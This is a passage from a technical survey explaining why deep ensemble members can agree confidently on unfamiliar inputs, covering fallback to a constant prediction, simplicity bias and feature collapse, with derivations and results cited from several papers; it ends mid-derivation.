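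Suppose the last layer of an age predictor gives the first of two features a weight of 5, ignores the second, and has a bias of 33. The feature vector (4, 3) gives a predicted age of 53. The vector (0.3, 4.99) has almost the same length but gives 34.5, because it lies almost entirely along the second feature, which the layer ignores.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps on a four-layer network shown rotated digits and a 20-layer network shown noisy CIFAR-10 images. In the later layers, the average of $\|W\phi\|^2$ fell as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of $\phi$ lay along the main directions of $W$. When they set the signal entering a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the networks' output was close to the optimal constant solution. Similar trends appeared in a larger ImageNet network, and in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.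 The exceptions were also consistent with this explanation, since adversarial digits and the noisy faces produced larger features than the originals.

The biases need not add up to the optimal constant solution. For a linear last layer with weights $w$, trained to a minimum of the squared error, setting the derivative with respect to the bias to zero gives

$$b=\bar y-w^\top\bar\phi,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label and $\bar\phi$ the average feature vector. The bias equals the average label only if the weights' average response to the training features is zero. That the accumulated biases come close is an empirical finding.

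Kang and colleagues' theory covers an idealised case, a deep ReLU network without biases that learns to separate two classes by gradient descent with tiny steps. Earlier work shows that such training heads towards small weights that still classify every training example with some margin. In deep, wide networks this makes each weight matrix nearly rank one, so it responds to essentially one direction. Training inputs must produce large features, or the network couldn't classify them with that margin. Theorem 4.1 bounds the output for inputs whose features, in at least one layer, have little component along the direction that layer responds to.

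The stated bound has a term that doesn't vanish however deep the network is, although a tighter expression in the proof does shrink with depth. The theorem also doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise this, and their measurements support it.

A further result covers networks with one bias added at the end. If the classes have labels $+1$ and $-1$, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples with the smallest margin. It therefore favours the more common class only if that class is also more common among these examples. The result gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which keeps growing as training continues.

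### What the constant does to disagreement

Kang and colleagues trained each model five times, but they measured how far each run's predictions were from the constant, not how much the runs differed from one another on the same input. The effect on an ensemble is therefore an inference from their results.

Write member $m$'s prediction in a regression task as $c_m+s_m(x)$, where $c_m$ comes from the biases and $s_m(x)$ is the signal from the input. If an unfamiliar input scales every signal by a factor $\varepsilon$, the variance between members is

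$$\mathrm{Var}_m\big(c_m+\varepsilon s_m(x)\big),$$

which tends to $\mathrm{Var}_m(c_m)$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. This is small if every $c_m$ is near the average label. Suppose five age predictors all have $c_m=33$, and that their signals for a familiar face are 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. Their predictions have a standard deviation of 2.8 years. If an unfamiliar image produces signals a tenth as large, the predictions lie between 34.6 and 35.4, with a standard deviation of 0.28 years. The ensemble then appears ten times surer about the unfamiliar image.

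Nothing flags this if the members predict only a number, because 35 is a plausible age and their predictions differ little. The ensemble members in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* also have no output for noise, so their disagreement is the only measure of uncertainty. According to the paper, users must check empirically whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

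If the members also predict a variance, each member's predicted variance rises towards the variance of all the labels, while the variance between their means falls. The usual decomposition counts the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. The rise in the aleatoric part would serve as a warning, but anyone who looks only at the epistemic part would see the uncertainty go down.

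In classification with balanced classes, the members would all approach equal probabilities for every class. Mutual information then falls towards zero, but predictive entropy rises towards its maximum, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes. The members agree without being confident. This resembles Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet results, where entropy detected unfamiliar pictures better than mutual information did.

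Entropy protects much less against confident agreement when one class dominates the training labels. In MolHIV, one of the datasets in the graph-network study, only about 3.5% of the molecules are positive. The optimal constant solution gives "negative" a probability of 0.965, and its entropy is only 0.15 nats. Ensemble members that fell back on it would all confidently predict "negative". For a condition that affects one patient in a thousand, the shared confidence would be 0.999.

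### Choosing a cautious constant

Because the labels and the loss determine the constant, a designer can choose them so that the constant leads to caution. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task that gives a reward of 1 for a correct class, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained networks to predict the reward of each action with squared error. With ten balanced classes, the optimal constant solution predicts $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on it abstains.

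The payoff-predicting networks abstained more often as the shift grew, and increasingly outperformed standard classifiers, which almost never abstained. The comparison somewhat favors these networks, because the standard classifiers just picked the most probable class. With these payoffs, abstaining is better whenever the probability of the best class is below 0.8, and a classifier that followed this rule would also abstain more as its confidence fell. If the members of an ensemble fell back on a constant prediction that led them to abstain, their agreement there would be harmless.

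Sometimes only part of the training set determines the constant. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that as questions become less familiar, language models default to the distribution of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. Changing only how those examples were labelled or rewarded changed the default. Under one reward the models guessed at random, and under another they declined to answer.

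### When networks converge and when they diverge

The same network can fall back on a constant prediction and still become certain far along a ray. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of length at most one, while Hein and colleagues' theorem lets the length grow without limit. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$ for positive $\alpha$, so making an input a thousand times larger turns a logit difference of 0.01 into 10.

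Suppose five members have logit differences of $0.03\alpha$, $0.02\alpha$, $-0.01\alpha$, $0.01\alpha$ and $-0.02\alpha$ along a ray. At $\alpha=1$, all five predict probabilities close to $1/2$.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Average confidence of a member | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | below 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

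Predictive entropy stays high throughout because the slopes have different signs. If all the slopes had the same sign, the members' predictions would still be uncertain at $\alpha=1$ but would agree with high confidence far from the training data.

Ordinary images can't move far along a ray because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues found high confidence within the valid pixel range by searching near noise images, but such searches resemble the adversarial changes that Kang and colleagues list as an exception. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) attribute confident errors on unfamiliar datasets less to extrapolation than to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the last layer's representations. Unfamiliar inputs that overlap in this way don't produce a weak signal, so there is no reason to expect the network to fall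 back on the constant.

The number of input dimensions also matters. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* analyses infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Averaged over random starts, their prediction at $x$ is a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i\Theta(x,x_i)$ over the training inputs, where the kernel $\Theta(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly learning from $x_i$ changes the output at $x$. The paper suggests that in very high dimensions this kernel is nearly constant for inputs of modest size, so every unfamiliar input gets nearly the same prediction.

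A simplified case shows why the prediction would be the average label. Let the kernel equal $c$ between any two different inputs and $c+\delta$ between an input and itself. Solving for the weights $a_i$ gives a prediction at any new input of

$$\bar y\,\frac{cN}{cN+\delta},$$

which approaches $\bar y$ as the number of training examples $N$ grows. For very large inputs a ReLU network's kernel is no longer constant, and the prediction can grow without limit.

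Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Exactness at Inference*. They expect predictions to diverge in regression networks with low-dimensional inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and to converge to a constant where softmax, normalisation or high-dimensional inputs limit the output. A network can also level off at a constant other than the optimal one. They fitted a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, to $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3. Outside that range its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the average of $x^2$ over the training range is 3. Ensemble members that level off in this way could settle at different values and so still disagree.

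Ensemble members can also agree when their predictions keep growing or falling instead of settling at a constant. Rocha and colleagues trained ensembles of six networks on $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, using points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and tested them between 2.2 and 4 units away. The error was above 4, and the members' disagreement was less than a quarter of it. On a second target, $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, disagreement outside the training range was 9% of the error. They attribute the low disagreement to every ReLU member continuing in a straight line in the same direction.

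A range check on the predictions would have caught the failure on the sine target, because the true values lie between $-1$ and 1 and errors above 2 require predictions outside that interval. It would not catch members that had fallen back on the average label. Rocha and colleagues consider this convergence in some respects the more dangerous failure, because a plausible middle value arouses less suspicion than a prediction that is visibly diverging.

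## Members that learn the same simple features

A network gives a constant output when an unfamiliar input produces only a weak signal in its later layers. But many unfamiliar inputs produce a strong signal, because they contain a feature the network learned to respond to, such as a colour typical of one class on an object from another. If every member of an ensemble learned to respond to that feature, the members will agree confidently.

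Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones, makes ensemble members more likely to learn the same features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) illustrates this bias with a classifier that separates white swans from bears. Colour is easier to compute than shape and gives the right answer for almost every image except those of polar bears, while shape is almost always right. If all members of an ensemble relied on colour, they would all classify a polar bear as a swan.

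### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

In a linear coordinate, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between $-1$ and $-0.1$, so one linear piece separates them. In a $k$-slab coordinate, the two classes occupy $k$ alternating intervals. With three slabs, one class is in the middle and the other is on both sides, so separating them takes a V-shaped function with two pieces. Five slabs take four pieces, and seven take six.

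The synthetic datasets combine 50 such coordinates. LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 coordinates with 5 slabs, and MS-(5,7) has one coordinate with 5 slabs and 49 with 7. Each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues also built an image dataset by stacking an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph in each picture. One class pairs the digit 0 with an automobile, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. They treat the digit as the simple feature and the photograph as the complex one.

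Randomising one feature at test time shows whether a trained network uses it. The test replaces the feature's value in each input with the value from another randomly chosen input, which destroys the feature's relation to the label but leaves the rest of the input unchanged. The network depends on the feature if performance drops to chance, and ignores it if performance and logits stay the same. The score in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0.5 for guessing on these datasets.

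| Dataset | Networks | Score with the simplest feature randomised | Score with all other features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | six fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | the same kinds | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

All the networks relied only on the simplest feature, although they could learn the complex ones. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy from the slabs, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the vehicle photographs alone. Even when the data had 249 complex features and one simple one, a wide network used only the simple one.

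When the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR images are randomised, about half of the images pair a 0 with a truck or a 1 with an automobile. No training image has either pairing, yet randomising the photographs left the logits essentially unchanged, so even a score computed from the logits couldn't flag these images. Shah and colleagues warn that methods that detect distribution shift from a model's outputs may fail for this reason.

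They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. The data have one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and $d-2$ coordinates of pure noise. After a constant number of gradient steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are about $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate, ignoring logarithmic factors. When $d$ is large, this happens with probability close to 1 over the random initialization and data sample. A different seed will therefore almost never produce a member that relies on the slab coordinate.

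### Two features in conflict

The data in this proof, without the noise coordinates, make a convenient example. Class A has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=\pm1$, and class B has $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=0$. Let each member's logit difference, A minus B, be

$$g(x)=a\,x_1+b\,(2|x_2|-1),$$

where $a$ is the weight on the simple feature and $b$ the weight on the complex one. On every training input, the correct class leads by $a+b$. The training loss is $\ln(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, which depends only on the sum, so the data don't determine how a member should divide its weight between the two features.

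At the input $(1,0)$, $x_1$ indicates A and $x_2$ indicates B, so the logit difference is $a-b$. The table compares three ensembles of five members each. Every member has $a+b=6$ and therefore a training loss of 0.0025.

| Weights of the members | Probabilities for A at $(1,0)$ | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rely on $x_1$, with $b$ from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ | 0.996 to 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
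| Three rely only on $x_1$, two only on $x_2$ | 0.998 (three), 0.002 (two) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| All weight both features equally | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Simplicity bias leads to the first ensemble, which gives class A a probability of 0.997, with almost no variance across members, at an input where the training data support both classes equally. The user would see the uncertainty in the other two, through disagreement among members in the second and high entropy in the third.

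Real data can have the same structure. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, test their method on BAR, a set of photographs of human actions. In its training images, each action always appears with one type of background, such as climbing with rocks. The test images show the same actions elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. A network that recognises rocks can fit the training labels as well as one that recognises climbing. Other datasets contain a few exceptions to the pattern. In CelebA, a collection of faces, more than 99% of the training images with blond hair show women, and Tiwari and Shenoy describe classifiers that label blond men as female.

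The simple feature isn't always the wrong one, as Tiwari and Shenoy note. It may be the most reliable predictor in a dataset. An ensemble that relies on it then answers correctly, but the members' agreement still isn't evidence that they learned any other feature.

### Ensembles on the slab datasets

Shah and colleagues ran ensembles of fully connected networks on two datasets and got opposite results. They chose training sets small enough that single networks overfit, but large enough that those networks still did better than chance.

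In the first dataset, MS-5, every coordinate is a 5-slab, so all features are equally simple and equally predictive. Networks with different starting weights relied on different coordinates. A single network reached about 75% test accuracy. Ensembles of five improved on this by about 15% and ensembles of ten by about 20%, because averaging cancelled much of the members' separate overfitting.

The second dataset was a noisy version of LMS-7. It has many 7-slab coordinates that predict the label perfectly and one linear coordinate that, for half of the examples, takes a random value between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ unrelated to the label. A classifier that uses only the linear coordinate can only guess on those examples, so its best accuracy is $1-0.5/2=75\%$. Every member still relied on this coordinate. The members learned essentially the same boundary and misclassified the same inputs, and ensembles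 of three, five and ten all had a test accuracy of 75%.

Tuning doesn't remove the problem. Shah and colleagues used less noise, so that the linear coordinate allows 95% accuracy, and searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. The best network at each of six sizes reached only 94.0% to 94.9% and didn't use the features that allow perfect accuracy.

These ensemble results measure accuracy, so they show that members make the same mistakes but not how confident the members were. The mistakes occur where the linear coordinate is close to zero, and members may well be unsure there. Confident agreement is more likely on an input like $(1,0)$ above, where the simple feature has a clear value and the complex ones contradict it.

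An adversary can also exploit the shared feature. Shah and colleagues computed universal adversarial perturbations, which are single fixed changes that mislead a network when added to almost any input. These perturbations were nearly identical for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the same slab data, and on LMS-5 the linear coordinate accounted for 99.6% of their size. So a perturbation designed for one ensemble member would probably mislead the others.

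### Low-dimensional dependence on photographs

In an ordinary photograph, nobody can list the features in advance and randomise them one at a time. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, replace named features with directions in input space. Let $P$ be the projection onto a small number of directions and $P_\perp$ the projection onto everything else. They mix two inputs,

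$$\tilde x=Px^{(1)}+P_\perp x^{(2)},$$

and call a network $f$ biased if $f(\tilde x)\approx f(x^{(1)})$ for any two inputs from the data, so that the part from $x^{(2)}$ hardly matters. They add the condition that a new network trained only on $P_\perp x$ must also be accurate. Without it, a network that ignored irrelevant parts of the input would count as biased.

Their main theorem covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, on data whose coordinates are independent once the class is known. If a straight boundary separates the classes with a large enough gap in one coordinate, $x_1$, and in no other, and if training converges, the network ends up, apart from its scale, as

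$$f(x)\propto\max(0,\gamma x_1+1)-\max(0,1-\gamma x_1).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the distance of the nearest training values of $x_1$ from zero, and the theorem requires $\gamma\ge1$. This function depends only on $x_1$, no matter how many other coordinates predict the label through a curved boundary, and it is the same for every random start. Members that met the theorem's conditions would therefore predict the same class at every input, even far from the data. Real ensemble members have finite width and stop training early, so this is a limiting case.

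In their experiments, Morwani and colleagues froze a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only a small head network with 100 hidden units on the ResNet-50's 2,048 output features, and chose $P$ from the main directions of the head's first layer.

| Dataset | Directions in $P$ | Accuracy | Accuracy on mixed inputs, scored by the label of $x^{(1)}$ | The same, scored by the label of $x^{(2)}$ |
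|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and Waterbirds contains images of water and land birds against matching or mismatching backgrounds. At most ten of the 2,048 directions determined nearly all the predictions. Replacing the other directions still changed the logits by 25% to 39% of their size, so the dependence is less extreme than in Shah and colleagues' data.

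Morwani and colleagues also compared two heads trained from separate random starts, as in a deep ensemble. Within each class, the correlation between the two heads' logits was above 99% on all four datasets. Of the inputs that the more accurate head got wrong, the other head got 6.6% right on Imagenette with ten classes, 3.9% with two, 2.9% on Waterbirds and none on MNIST-CIFAR.

Both heads use the same frozen features, so some of the shared mistakes must come from the ResNet-50. Simplicity bias also contributes. When the second head could use only the directions that the first had ignored, the share of separate mistakes with two Imagenette classes rose from 3.9% to 21%, so the frozen features contained other usable information. The result is most relevant to people who save compute by training an ensemble of heads on one pretrained model.

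### What else the members share

The members' shared architecture and optimiser could also push them towards the same features, as could shared data augmentation or pretrained weights.

On constructed data, changing the architecture or the optimiser did not change which feature the networks relied on. All four image architectures relied on the digit in MNIST-CIFAR, so an ensemble with one of each would agree on a 0 paired with a truck. Shah and colleagues also combined three optimisers with four activation functions, and every combination relied only on the simplest feature. Scaling the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 did not change this either.

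Starting from a trained network helped a little. Shah and colleagues blended the weights of a randomly initialised network with those of one that already relied on 7-slab features, then trained the result on data with a linear coordinate. When the trained network contributed no more than half of the blend, training shifted all the reliance to the linear coordinate. When it contributed more, the network kept some reliance on the slabs but still learned to use the linear coordinate.

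Mixing different kinds of models looks more promising on natural images. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They paired a ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in progressively larger ways: only the random start, then training settings such as weight decay, the architecture, the training objective, and finally the training dataset. They limited most comparisons to models with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that a stronger partner couldn't explain the results. For each pair, they measured the fraction of test images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly.

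This fraction was lowest for pairs that differed only in the random start, as ensemble members do, and it grew as the models differed more. The accuracy of the combined pair grew with it. A ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy reached 83.4% when combined with ALIGN, a model with 75.5% accuracy that was trained on a separate large collection of images and captions. In a pair of ResNet-50s, neither model was clearly more confident than the other on the images that only it classified correctly. When a ResNet-50 was paired with CLIP, another model trained on images and captions, each model was more confident than the other on the images that only it classified correctly. CLIP did better on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on nature.

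Training data seem to matter more than architecture in both sets of results. All four architectures learned the digit because it predicts the MNIST-CIFAR labels, while a model trained on other images, for another objective, could be expected to learn other features. But the most different models in the comparison differed in both dataset and objective, so it can't isolate the effect of either. The comparison also dates from 2021 and measures mistakes on ordinary ImageNet images. Two models pretrained on much the same web images may make more similar errors, and lower error overlap on familiar images may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

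Data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, is usually the same for all members too. If the alterations change colours, every member learns to give colour less weight. Different random draws of the same alterations add little variety. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work showing that networks that share the early part of training, then continue with different augmentations and batch orders, end up in the same region of low loss, or basin.

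Lion and colleagues used this to test what a shared start costs. They trained one ResNet20, a small image network, up to such a point, then continued training five copies separately with different batch orders. Their results show how much of an ensemble's advantage survives:

| Dataset | Single network | Five copies with a shared start | Deep ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
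| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.9% |

Copies that shared part of their training kept about 80% of the deep ensemble's gain over a single network on CIFAR-10, but only 53% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet. The shared part could be as short as a few epochs. Pretraining lasts much longer, so it probably makes the members even less varied.

### Evidence that members differ

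The accuracy gains in the last column are evidence against the strongest version of the simplicity argument, in which all members learn the same boundary. Averaging the predictions of five ResNet20s improved accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 7.5 on Tiny ImageNet. If the networks had all learned one boundary, as in the noisy LMS-7 experiment, averaging would not have improved accuracy.

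Fort and colleagues gave the usual explanation for the gains in 2019, in work that both Lion and colleagues and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite. Networks trained from different random starts end up in different basins, with different weights and different predictions. Networks sampled from around a single training run can have quite different weights but still make similar predictions. So different random starts do give an ensemble variety that methods using less compute lack.

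Lion and colleagues point out that networks in different basins can compute the same function and differ only in the order of their hidden units. They also used distillation to train networks within one basin to imitate the members of a deep ensemble, which closed much of the accuracy gap between single-basin and deep ensembles. A single basin therefore contains varied solutions, but ordinary training within it doesn't find them without information from other basins.

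The most extreme findings about simplicity bias also come from constructed data, where one feature is much simpler than the rest and predicts the label perfectly or nearly so. Shah and colleagues conjecture that these findings extend to natural data. In photographs, several cues of similar simplicity usually predict a class imperfectly, which is closer to MS-5, where ensembles helped.

Shah and colleagues suggest that in practice ensembles improve accuracy by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, without learning complex ones such as shape. Members could then disagree often on ordinary images and still agree on an unfamiliar one whose simple features mostly indicate the same class. Suppose, for example, that each of five members relies on one of 50 equally simple features, chosen at random, and that for some input 45 of the features indicate class A and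 five indicate class B. All five members would use different features in about 81% of such ensembles, but all five would still choose A in about 59% of them ($0.9^5\approx0.59$).

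## Unfamiliar inputs mapped onto familiar features

An ensemble member's feature map, the layers before the last one, can give a photographed house number almost the same vector as a truck from the training set. The member then predicts "truck" for both, with nearly the same confidence. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines feature collapse as the mapping of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same location in feature space. Relying on a few simple features makes collapse more likely, since a network that responds only to colour gives similar vectors to everything white.

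A two-dimensional experiment shows how a network can map unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features. The training data formed two round clouds of points, one per class, and a grid of unrelated points covered the space around them. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole grid onto a single line, so that one point from an area without training data landed on top of one class's training data. A second network kept the points' relative positions. It had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances.

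The same thing happens in a simpler case. Suppose class A lies around $(2,0)$ and class B around $(-2,0)$, and the feature map returns only the first coordinate. This separates the classes perfectly, but it also maps the point $(2,50)$ to the centre of class A.

### Why classification training permits collapse

A property that all training images share can't separate their classes, so a feature map that ignores the property can reach the same loss as one that records it. For example, a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays doesn't need a feature that records whether its input is an X-ray. Training also suppresses properties that vary within a class if they would otherwise disturb the logits.

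Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a stronger claim for an idealised loss. They divide each input into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, which identify the kind of image and are independent of the class features. The network's representation $z$ minimises

$$\mathcal L=I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one variable carries about another. The first term penalises everything the representation retains about the input, and the second rewards what it retains about the label. If all the training data come from one domain, then any representation that minimises this loss and keeps everything needed to predict the label has $I(x_d;z)=0$. Information about the domain adds to the penalty and earns no reward. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur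 because it ignores that he is purple.

Ordinary cross-entropy has no such penalty, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. They use Fano's inequality, which links missing information to unavoidable errors, to argue that a representation with only a little domain information also detects images from other domains unreliably. But the network's loss depends only on its training inputs, so a representation could carry no information about the domain on those inputs and still respond strongly to an image from another domain. The theorem explains why training doesn't discourage collapse, but it doesn't prove that a handwritten digit and an X-ray will get the same features.

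The experiments suggest partial collapse. Yang and colleagues report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which would be 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for guessing. Models trained on medical images had a rate of 53% when the foreign images were MNIST digits, which look nothing like medical scans. A ResNet-50 that they pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on single-domain data had a rate of 38.9% on images from other domains, compared with 0.9% for a pretrained network without fine-tuning, scored by distance to the nearest training features. Training on the labels of one domain seems to remove information that broader training retains. But the network without fine-tuning was worse at detecting new classes within the training domain, with a rate of 79.7% against 61.8% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

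### Why a different last layer doesn't help

If a feature map $\phi$ gives a new input $x'$ and a training input $x$ the same vector, then $g(\phi(x'))=g(\phi(x))$ for every function $g$. This holds whether $g$ is a softmax layer, a Bayesian last layer like the one Kristiadi and colleagues used to reduce confidence far from the training data, or a model of the density of the training vectors in feature space.

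When the vectors are close but not identical, $g$ could in principle separate them. If they lie within a distance $e$ of each other and the output of $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the outputs differ by at most $Le$. A last layer steep enough to tell the two inputs apart would also react strongly to differences of that size between ordinary inputs of the same class, and would probably generalise badly.

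Deep kernel learning illustrates the problem. It replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points, and trains it together with the feature map. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two versions of this method on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN's street numbers. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random SVHN image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 test image. With an unconstrained feature map, one version scored 0.498, no better than chance, and the other 0.876. With a constrained feature map, they scored 0.959 and 0.958. All four models classified at least 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so accuracy on familiar data was of little use for detecting the failure.

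The training objective of deep kernel learning encourages feature collapse. Ignoring observation noise, it contains a penalty of $\tfrac12\log|K|$, where the matrix $K$ holds the similarities between the feature vectors of the training inputs. For two training inputs with the same target value and similarity $\rho$, the determinant is $1-\rho^2$, so the penalty falls as $\rho$ approaches 1.

| Similarity $\rho$ | Determinant | Penalty $\tfrac12\log\lvert K\rvert$ |
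|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | $-0.14$ |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | $-1.96$ |
| 0.9999 | 0.0002 | $-4.26$ |

The objective improves without limit as the feature map moves the two points together, although a real network's limited capacity prevents this in practice. The proof applies to deep kernel learning and doesn't carry over to softmax classifiers. It also covers only pairs of training points, so it makes the collapse of unfamiliar inputs likely but not certain.

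### Testing for collapse with feature densities

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* contains a test for whether a trained network gives unfamiliar images the same feature vectors as familiar ones. The test fits one Gaussian per class to the feature vectors of the training images, then compares the density of this model at the features of familiar test images with its density at the features of unfamiliar images. Images with the same feature vector have the same density, so if the two sets of densities don't overlap, none of the tested unfamiliar images shares a feature vector with a tested familiar one.

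The test can rule out collapse on the images tested, but overlapping densities don't prove it. Two vectors on opposite sides of a class centre can have equal densities and still be far apart, and a Gaussian may also fit the features poorly.

Networks trained on a mixture of clean and ambiguous handwritten digits were first tested on images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. When low feature density was used to detect unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.71 for LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and 0.89 for VGG-16, a deeper one without residual connections. In both, the densities of digits and clothes overlapped. A ResNet-18 with residual connections and spectral normalisation reached 0.999, with no overlap. Softmax entropy was a mediocre signal for all three networks, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84, so the ResNet-18's features separated digits from clothes much more clearly than its predictions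 did.

The comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN helps to explain the large improvement from constraints in van Amersfoort and colleagues' experiment. Their unconstrained models used VGG-19, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation, so the architecture changed along with the constraint. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* varies the two separately, averaging over 25 runs:

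| Network | Density AUROC without spectral normalisation | Density AUROC with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (no residual connections) | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 (residual connections) | 0.961 | 0.979 |

Changing the architecture made a much larger difference than adding spectral normalisation, which barely helped VGG-16. A plausible reason is that a residual connection passes a layer's input to the next layer, so the network loses less of it. But VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet also differ in size and accuracy, which could account for part of the gap.

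### A bound on the spread of an ensemble

The consequence for an ensemble follows from a short calculation. Take two classes, A and B, and let member $m$ have the feature map $\phi_m$ and the logit difference

$$f_m(x)=w_m^\top\phi_m(x)+b_m.$$

Suppose member $m$ maps the new input $x'$ to within $e_m$ of the features of a training input $x$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its logit difference moves by at most

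$$|f_m(x')-f_m(x)|=\big|w_m^\top\big(\phi_m(x')-\phi_m(x)\big)\big|\le\|w_m\|\,e_m.$$

Let $S(x)$ be the standard deviation of the members' logit differences at $x$. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the shifts is at most their root mean square. Therefore

$$S(x')\le S(x)+\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|w_m\|^2e_m^2}.$$

For example, suppose five members have logit differences of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 at a training image of class A, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Suppose also that every $\|w_m\|$ is 5 and that the feature distances $e_m$ between this image and a new one are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The members' logit differences can then change by at most 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, which have a root mean square of 0.97. At the new image, the standard deviation is at most 2.39 and no logit difference is below 7.5. So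 whatever the new image shows, every member gives class A a probability of at least 0.9994, and the predictive entropy is at most 0.002 nats.

The distances $e_m$ mean little by themselves. Making a member's features ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller would leave its predictions unchanged but make $e_m$ ten times larger. Only the product $\|w_m\|e_m$ matters, and it has to be small compared with the logit difference at the training input.

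Members can also agree when their features haven't collapsed, because a feature change affects the logit difference only through its component along $w_m$. In a Wide ResNet with 640 features and ten classes, the softmax probabilities depend on at most nine directions of the feature vector, so a change in any of the other 631 doesn't affect them. A density model could detect an unfamiliar image that is far from the training data in those directions, but the member's prediction wouldn't change.

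*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports how well networks trained on CIFAR-100 separated its images from those in SVHN. The feature density of a single Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation had an AUROC of 0.875. For an ensemble of five such networks, the AUROC was 0.795 for predictive entropy and 0.770 for mutual information. These results suggest that one network's features can retain a difference that the predictions of all five reflect less well.

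### Collapse onto different training examples

The bound assumes that every member maps the new input close to the same training input. In practice, member $m$ may map it close to a training input $x_m$ of its own. If all of these inputs belong to class A, and member $m$'s logit difference at $x_m$ is at least $\gamma_m$, then

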